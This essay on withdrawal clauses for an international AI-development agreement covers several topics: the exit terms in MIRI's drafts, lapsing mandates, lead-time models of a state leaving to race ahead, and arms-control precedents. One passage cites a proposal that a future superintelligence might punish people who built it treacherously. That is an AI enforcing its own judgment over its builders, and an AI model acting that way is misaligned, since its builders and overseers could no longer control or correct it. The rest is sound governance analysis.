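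A small country that imports its chips has almost none of this leverage. It might pay less than 1 per cent of the budget, and if it left, inspectors would lose sight of only a few machines. Its best threat would be to let foreign companies train AI there without supervision, but other members could stop selling it chips. A few smaller economies would be exceptions, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, which makes most of those chips. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the United States and China on the council.

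Small countries could also act together. Britain withdrew from UNIDO sixteen years after the United States did, and eight more countries, including France and Belgium, left over the next five years. But most withdrawals involve one country with its own complaint, and MIRI's exit terms would discourage a joint departure because each country would have to give up its large chip clusters. The first article of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the disadvantage of leaving explicit by reserving the supervised use of large AI systems for members.

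The threat of leaving is even less useful against a state that controls the agency, because that state has no reason to leave. The United States, which has a veto in the UN Security Council and the largest share of votes at the World Bank, did not put the UN or the World Bank on its list of 66. If the United States and China used their control of the revised MIRI council to approve their own companies' projects quickly and delay everyone else's, a small member could leave in protest, but the two governments would lose little.

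Weaker members usually need protection that works while they remain members. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes how the founders of major post-war organizations wrote legal safeguards into their treaties to balance the interests of strong and weak members. Countries also seem to treat exit as insurance against being outvoted, since withdrawal clauses are more common in organizations that decide by majority than in those that require unanimity.

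A government can also use the threat of leaving against an agency that is doing its job properly. Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 after the court began examining abuses there, and the Philippines left in 2019 after the court took up killings in the country's war on drugs. Vabulas told Khan that states which carry out a threat to leave are often trying to escape accountability. If a large member of an AI agency threatened to leave over an inspection, officials might drop the inspection to keep the member. Easy exit would then protect a government that was cheating as much as one with a fair complaint.

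### A mandate that lapses

Members could instead limit how long the agency keeps its powers. The treaty's ban on dangerous training would continue, but the agency's authority to make new rules would end after, say, two years unless the members renewed it. A government that disliked the agency's conduct could then vote against renewal without leaving or giving up its chips. Officials would have to defend their record at each renewal, even to members whose departure would do the agency little harm.

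MIRI's drafts already apply this idea to the director-general's thirty-day emergency orders, but an order that the council has approved has no end date.

If an agency's mandate expires unless renewed, the voting rule for renewal would determine which states the expiry could protect. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a team to determine who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for an attack with the nerve agent sarin. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed renewing the team's mandate, and the team's work ended that November. The following year the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state has a veto, voted by 82 to 24 to let the convention's staff identify those responsible. Requiring every major power's consent for renewal gives a state under investigation a way to end the investigation. A majority vote avoids this, but a superpower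 that loses the vote might leave the agreement.

Renewal dates also give large members an easy time to leave. The treaty behind the International Tin Council, which tried to keep tin prices stable, expired in 1982. The United States and Brazil did not sign the next one, so they left without having to give notice. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price. New technology and sales by non-members were much of the reason, so the two departures were at most part of it. An AI agreement could reduce this danger by keeping members' duties in force after the agency's mandate ends.

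That would not be enough if inspections also stopped, since nobody could check whether members were performing those duties. It would be safer to let only the power to impose new restrictions lapse, along with any restrictions that members had not renewed. Inspectors would keep working under a separate, permanent mandate. This would not prevent some abuses, such as inspectors stealing company secrets, but it would deal with an agency that forbids too much.

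### A ban on harmless research

Suppose the agency bans research on training medical AI systems with fewer X-ray images. Its director-general fears the methods could also make much larger systems cheaper to train. Later tests show the methods don't work on large systems, but the agency keeps the ban.

A small country with 200 H100 chips and a good hospital research institute could soon resume the research if it could leave on three months' notice and keep its chips. The agency would lose very little, so the country's threat to leave would probably not by itself change the rule for anyone else. Under MIRI's terms, the country would have to wait twelve months and would lose its main cluster, so it could do only some of the research.

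The United States would do much better with an easy exit. The agency's officials would have several months to avoid losing a fifth of the budget and their access to American data centres. They might lift the ban, or just exempt American hospitals and leave it in place for the small country. In MIRI's revised version, the United States would not need to threaten to leave, because it could refuse to extend the order after thirty days. In the website version, a majority of the council could outvote it.

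Now suppose that 60 of 100 members oppose the ban. They could threaten to leave together, but leaving might wreck an agreement that they otherwise support. They have a better option under the website version, because all the members elect ten of the fifteen council seats, five each year. A united majority could fill two-thirds of the council after two annual elections, though the rules on regional balance might make that harder. In the revised version the 60 have no vote on the council, so if the United States and China both want the ban, the 60 can only complain or leave.

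| Terms | Small state | United States | Majority of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy exit, chips kept | Can leave and resume the research, but probably cannot change the rule | Can probably win a change, or an exemption for itself | Can threaten a joint exit that might end the agreement |
| MIRI, website version | Can leave after a year without its main cluster | Can be outvoted on the council | Can replace ten of fifteen council members in two years |
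| MIRI, revised version | Can leave after a year without its main cluster | Can veto the ban after thirty days | Has no vote on the ban |
| Restrictions lapse after two years unless a majority renews them | Has one vote and needs allies | Has one vote, but can put pressure on others | Can let the ban end |

The lapse rule is the only one of these that lets the 60 members end the ban for everyone without leaving or first winning control of the council. But if the agency imposed the ban just after a renewal vote, the hospital institute might have to wait almost two years, longer than it would take the country to leave under MIRI's terms. Members could shorten the wait by requiring a vote on each new restriction within six months. They would then have to vote much more often, and a needed restriction could lapse because too few governments understood the evidence in time.

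## Whether easy exit weakens limits on an AI race

The right to leave gives the United States or China some influence over an agency, but each also knows that the other may leave. This matters more for a limit on AI training than for most treaties, because the first state to leave could begin forbidden work while its rivals still obey the limit. But a treaty that nobody can leave may attract few members, or only members that have promised very little. Scholars have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in treaties on trade and the environment.

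### Exit as insurance for states that join

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. A government that is unsure how a treaty will turn out can join knowing it can leave. This should lead more governments to join, and they may accept stricter duties than they would if they could not leave.

Uncertainty makes an exit clause more valuable as insurance. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reviews work by the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, who proposed in 2001 that states want more flexible agreements when the future is harder to predict, when they disagree more about dividing the gains, and when more states take part. A global AI agreement would meet all three conditions.

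Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, reached a similar conclusion about escape clauses, which let a state suspend an obligation for a time without leaving the treaty. In their mathematical model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then repeatedly set their trade barriers. In each round, an unpredictable shock may increase the pressure on either government to protect its own industries.

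If the penalty for using an escape clause is too small, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too large, a government under heavy pressure abandons the agreement altogether. A moderate penalty lets the government break the rules for one round, accept the penalty, and return to cooperating. Cooperation is then deeper and more durable than it would be without the clause.

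The clause also makes the initial deal easier to negotiate. Rosendorff and Milner cite James Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over a deal's terms the longer they expect it to last. MIRI's drafts have unlimited duration, so governments would have good reason to bargain hard over the ceiling and the control of chips. A way to adjust or leave the deal later could weaken that incentive.

Escape clauses modelled on those in trade agreements work only if the damage from using them is temporary. A country that raises its steel tariff for a year can lower it again, but one that suspends a compute limit for three months can keep using the model it trained in that time. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arms in the 1970s, had no escape mechanism of this kind. An AI agreement could require a state that trains above the limit to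 do so under inspection and share the result, but that would be closer to a joint project than an escape.

### What the record shows about joining

Koremenos and Nau examined a random sample of 142 treaties, 60 per cent of which had a withdrawal clause, according to Helfer. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sampled agreements, however, are between two states, and security is a broader category than arms control, where supreme-interests clauses are normal.

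Koremenos and Nau also found longer notice periods in treaties where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. An AI race fits that description, so practice in other fields would suggest a long notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) uses 619 environmental treaties to test whether exit terms affect who signs. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds of a state signing were more than ten times as high for a treaty with over twelve months' notice as for one with exactly twelve. For treaties with less than twelve months' notice, the odds were about a sixth as high as for those with exactly twelve. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if easy exit attracted members.

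These results are fragile because only about 2 per cent of the treaties, roughly a dozen, had such long notice periods, and between 1994 and 2004 long notice was associated with fewer signatures. Other results in the study may be more useful for an AI agreement. The researchers scored how much authority each treaty gave to an international body on a scale from 0 to 3, and each step up lowered the odds of signature by about 42 per cent. Provisions for punishing violations lowered the odds by about 85 per cent. The researchers used a similar scale for flexibility for states that remain members, such as exceptions and amendment rules, and each step up roughly doubled the odds.

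A strict AI agreement with a strong agency would probably need some flexibility to attract many members. Easy exit is one kind of flexibility, but Peacock and colleagues give more support to rules that let members adjust their duties without leaving.

### Why others' restraint may not keep a state in

Helfer also describes the drawback of using exit as insurance. Governments may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and a government that expects its partners to leave has less reason to invest in complying. John Setear, who studied the ozone treaties, concluded that banning exit outright would be best for cooperation. Helfer objects that this considers only a treaty already in force and ignores the states that would have refused to join it. A strict exit rule can usefully deter governments that are not serious about complying from joining, but an AI agreement needs both the United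 States and China to join.

A state loses more by leaving an agreement if the remaining members can exclude it from the benefits. A country that leaves a trade agreement, for example, loses its low tariffs. But if restraint in AI development prevents a global catastrophe, it protects every country, including one that has left. MIRI's drafts partly make up for this with members-only benefits.

In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of self-enforcing treaties from this problem. Because no world government can make states comply, a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose a country loses 10 by restraining itself, and every country, including that one, gains 3 as a result. A country acting alone would be 7 worse off, but if four acted together, each would gain 12 and be 2 better off overall.

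If one of the four left, the other three would receive only 9 each for their restraint, too little to justify it, so they would stop too and the departing country would gain nothing. With five members, one could leave, abandon its own restraint and still receive 12 from the other four, more than the 5 it would gain by staying. The stable treaty therefore has four members, however many countries exist. Barrett found that a self-enforcing treaty could have many members only when they gained little by cooperating.

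The four members stay because they expect the treaty to collapse if any of them leaves. Scher and colleagues worry that one country's withdrawal from an AI agreement would lead others to leave, but that risk also gives each government a reason to stay. An agreement between the United States and China could be self-enforcing, since neither would restrain itself for long if the other left.

The example assumes that a country gains nothing by being the first to leave. This is nearly true for pollution, because a few months' head start brings only a few months of cheaper production. In an AI race, the first country to leave may gain a lead that it keeps after the other follows.

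### A simple model of the lead

The following model is only an illustration. Country A gives notice of withdrawal in month 0, and its rival B gives notice d months later. Both must wait n months before they are free. A then needs T_A months to develop the forbidden capability, and B needs T_B months. A finishes in month n + T_A and B in month d + n + T_B, so A's lead is

(d + n + T_B) − (n + T_A) = d + T_B − T_A.

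A longer notice period delays the race without changing who wins or by how much. Suppose B follows one month after A, and A needs 4 months to build while B needs 12. Finke uses these two building times for data centres, and they are applied here to the whole project. A's lead is then 1 + 12 − 4 = 9 months. With three months' notice, A finishes in month 7 and B in month 16. With twelve months' notice, they finish in months 16 and 25.

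Eight of the nine months come from A's faster work, which would give it an advantage however the agreement ended. Leaving first adds only the month B takes to respond. For comparison, Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

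If the United States needed 4 months and China 11, leaving first would give the United States an 8-month lead. If China left first, it would still finish 6 months behind, since 1 + 4 − 11 = −6. Easy exit would therefore improve either country's position by only 1 month relative to the existing 7-month gap. That gap could narrow under a long agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under theirs.

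The results change more when the two countries face different conditions. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with the notice period fixed at twelve months.

| Assumption | A finishes | B finishes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Month 16 | Month 25 | 9 months |
| A secretly does three months of the work during its notice period | Month 13 | Month 25 | 12 months |
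| The treaty releases B as soon as A gives notice | Month 16 | Month 13 | −3 months |
| A alone gives up its chips and needs 18 months to replace them | Month 34 | Month 25 | −9 months |

If a state prepares in secret before leaving an agreement, its lead grows by however much work it completes before the limits stop applying to it. A longer notice period may even help that state by giving it more time to prepare unseen. Some preparation may also be legal, as it is before an expiry date.

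B could remove A's advantage if it did not have to serve its own notice period. But Helfer points out that lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so it does not entitle the other parties to stop complying. The treaty would have to release them expressly. If it did so on the day A gave notice, the length of the notice period would matter again. A would lead by six months with a three-month period, tie with B with a nine-month period, and finish three months behind with a twelve-month period.

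This rule would deter a first exit, but it could start a race before A had left. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the NPT after three months of bargaining, and an AI agreement might lose the chance to bargain A back in if B began training on the day A gave notice. A safer rule would release B only when A's withdrawal took effect, but let B prepare in the meantime.

Losing its chips puts A behind B if A needs more than nine months to replace them and B keeps its own. If B gives notice under the same clause, it must surrender its chips too, and A regains its nine-month lead if both take equally long to replace them. Under MIRI's revised draft, B might avoid this by staying in the agreement, since it would be the only council member left and could apparently change the limits by itself.

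Based on this model, drafters should probably pay more attention to how close each country is to developing the capability than to the notice period. If both countries needed twelve months to develop it, country A would gain a one-month lead by leaving first. If both needed two months, the lead would be the same, but everyone would have ten months less warning. Controls that keep both countries equally far from the capability, and as far as possible, would reduce the reward for leaving first and preserve time to respond.

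### When the lead is worth taking

A nine-month lead may be decisive if A can use its AI to speed up its own research or disable B's project, but it may be worth little if B can steal the model or if A needs years to turn the model into economic or military power. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, considers any agreement vulnerable because the advantage from defecting could be "tremendous" if a superintelligence turned out to be at least broadly aligned with human values.

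Let G be A's gain from the lead if the race ends well, C the cost of leaving, such as sanctions, and H the harm to A from a disaster. Let q be the chance that a race causes one. If A is sure that B would otherwise stay in the agreement, leaving pays when

(1 − q)G − C > qH.

With invented values of 100 for G, 10 for C and 1,000 for H, leaving is worthwhile for A only if it puts the chance of disaster below about 8 per cent. Scher and colleagues write that many experts think the chance of AI causing human extinction is around 10 per cent, and a government that agreed with them would stay in the agreement.

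Doubts about B can reverse that decision. Suppose there is a chance x that B will leave and race whatever A does. A's restraint then prevents a disaster only if B stays, and A also risks coming second, at a cost K. If the chance of disaster is the same whether one country races or both, leaving pays when

(1 − q)(G + xK) − C > (1 − x)qH.

If K is 100 and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, A should stay if it is certain that B will not race, but leave if it thinks the chance of B racing anyway is above about 10.5 per cent. Easy exit may therefore do more harm through the doubt it creates than through the month gained by leaving first. B makes the same calculation about A, so a little doubt on each side could end an agreement that both would prefer to keep.

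An agreement can survive more doubt if the penalty for leaving is heavier. Manheim proposes a public understanding that defectors should lose more than they gain. Under this proposal, a future superintelligence might enforce that understanding by refusing to reward people who had built it treacherously. Manheim thinks a system that did not care about treachery would be too untrustworthy for anyone to build sensibly.

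Manheim expects only a modest effect on incentives. That seems right, since a government willing to race has probably already convinced itself that its AI will be loyal. The proposal also fits poorly with a withdrawal clause. A state that gives notice, waits and then leaves has complied with the treaty, so it is not clear that it should count as a defector.

### Whether one exit leads to others

States rarely leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. But few of those treaties offered a departing state an advantage comparable to a lead in an AI race, so arms control treaties are a better comparison. North Korea's announcement that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not followed by a wave of withdrawals, but states have left several other arms control treaties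 since 2002.

The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. The treaty had restricted US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, in the hope that neither country would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Finke quotes President Bush's explanation that the treaty hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Withdrawal clearly changed what the United States did. Two days after leaving, it began work on interceptor silos in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited.

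Russia responded on 14 June by declaring that START II no longer bound it. That treaty would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it had never entered into force, and Russia lacked the money to replace those missiles quickly. Neither country began a rapid build-up. Bush and Putin had signed a treaty in May to reduce deployed warheads, and both arsenals shrank over the next decade. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. The withdrawal may have encouraged their development, although Russia's work on gliding warheads began in Soviet times.

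The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was already failing when the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and later said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied this. On the American account, the withdrawal was a response to Russia's change of behaviour, not its cause.

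The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty changed American behaviour. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. It could move so quickly because it had begun research on such missiles in 2017, and the treaty allowed research. A country could likewise prepare to leave a compute limit while still complying with it.

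The Open Skies Treaty provides better evidence that one exit can cause another. It lets members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military sites. The United States gave notice in May 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted some flights, and left that November. Russia stayed at first and asked the remaining members not to pass their photographs to the United States. When it did not get the assurances it wanted, it gave notice in June 2021 and left that December, while the other 32 members remained.

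Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and had invaded Ukraine. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal that March, and Finland announced its plan two weeks later. A shared threat and coordination explain the five exits better than a chain reaction in which each exit caused the next.

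The withdrawals mostly reflected a change of view after the invasion, although they also made new behaviour lawful. Poland has since planned to produce mines for its eastern border, while Estonia said when it decided to leave that it had no plans to acquire any. *Withdrawal symptoms*, an essay critical of the withdrawals, disputes the claim that landmines and cluster munitions have had "an enormous battlefield effect" in Ukraine. It finds similar arguments in Sweden, Denmark, Germany, Britain and Norway. One exit may make the arguments for leaving more respectable in other countries, even if it does not force them to leave.

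These cases also suggest how long a rival might take to respond. Russia suspended the INF Treaty on the day the United States gave notice, but it gave notice under Open Skies almost thirteen months after the United States did. If B took thirteen months to respond, instead of the one month assumed in the basic model, A's lead would grow from 9 months to 21. Russia could wait because Open Skies still let it photograph Europe. A rival's training run would be more urgent, but a government that distrusted its intelligence or was in the middle of an election might still take several months to respond.

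None of these exits could have given the departing state a permanent lead if its rivals were slow to respond. Missile defences took years to build, and landmines mainly affect the border where an army lays them. The fairly limited chain reactions in arms control are therefore only weak evidence that governments would respond calmly in an AI race.

### Leaving openly or cheating in secret

A government that wants to race can remain a member and secretly break the limit while its rivals continue to comply. Supporters of easy exit can reasonably argue that open withdrawal is safer because it warns the other members. Helfer makes a related point, describing easy exit as a safety valve for states that would otherwise become habitual violators.

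The lead-time model supports part of this reply. Suppose A begins forbidden work secretly in month 0, B discovers it after h months, and the breach allows B to respond without a notice period. B still needs d months to decide. A finishes in month T_A and B in month h + d + T_B, so A's lead is

h + d + T_B − T_A.

A secret exit gives A a longer lead than an open one, by exactly the time A goes undetected. If detection takes six months, A leads by 15 months instead of 9 and finishes two months before B notices. With an open exit, a twelve-month notice period does not change A's lead, but it gives B sixteen months' warning before A succeeds, which B can use to bargain, organize sanctions or prepare its own project.

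A government that wants to break a treaty may cheat in secret even if it could easily leave. Helfer asks why any government would leave publicly if it could cheat privately with little risk of detection. The Soviet Union had the right to leave the Biological Weapons Convention, but it stayed in and built a large secret weapons programme. Finke cites Boris Yeltsin's later admission of a violation. Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice but, if the American accusations are correct, it tested a banned missile while the treaty still restrained the United States.

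The evidence is similar for emergency clauses in human rights treaties, which let governments temporarily suspend some rights if they announce it. Helfer describes one study in which stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses. Another found that autocratic governments increased their violations during declared emergencies, even of rights they were not allowed to suspend. Legal exits may therefore appeal most to governments whose courts and voters make cheating difficult.

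One experiment gives the safety-valve argument some support. According to Helfer, researchers ran a prisoner's dilemma and let players leave for a fixed payment. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but all do better if everyone cooperates. The researchers expected cooperators to leave more often because they earned less, but more of the cheaters left. However, players who left could no longer affect the others or be affected by them, while a country that leaves an AI agreement could still endanger everyone.

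Whether governments would leave openly instead of cheating would depend mainly on how quickly inspectors could detect a violation. If detection took only weeks, a government would gain little more by cheating than by leaving, and would probably face heavier penalties. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. Detection should be better than under either treaty if an AI agreement constantly monitored large data centres and the violations were training runs that need thousands of chips, but not if small hidden clusters became powerful enough for banned training runs.

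The penalties also have to make cheating worse for a country than leaving. MIRI's revised draft may do the opposite for the United States and China, which would lose their chips if they left but could veto any finding that they had cheated.
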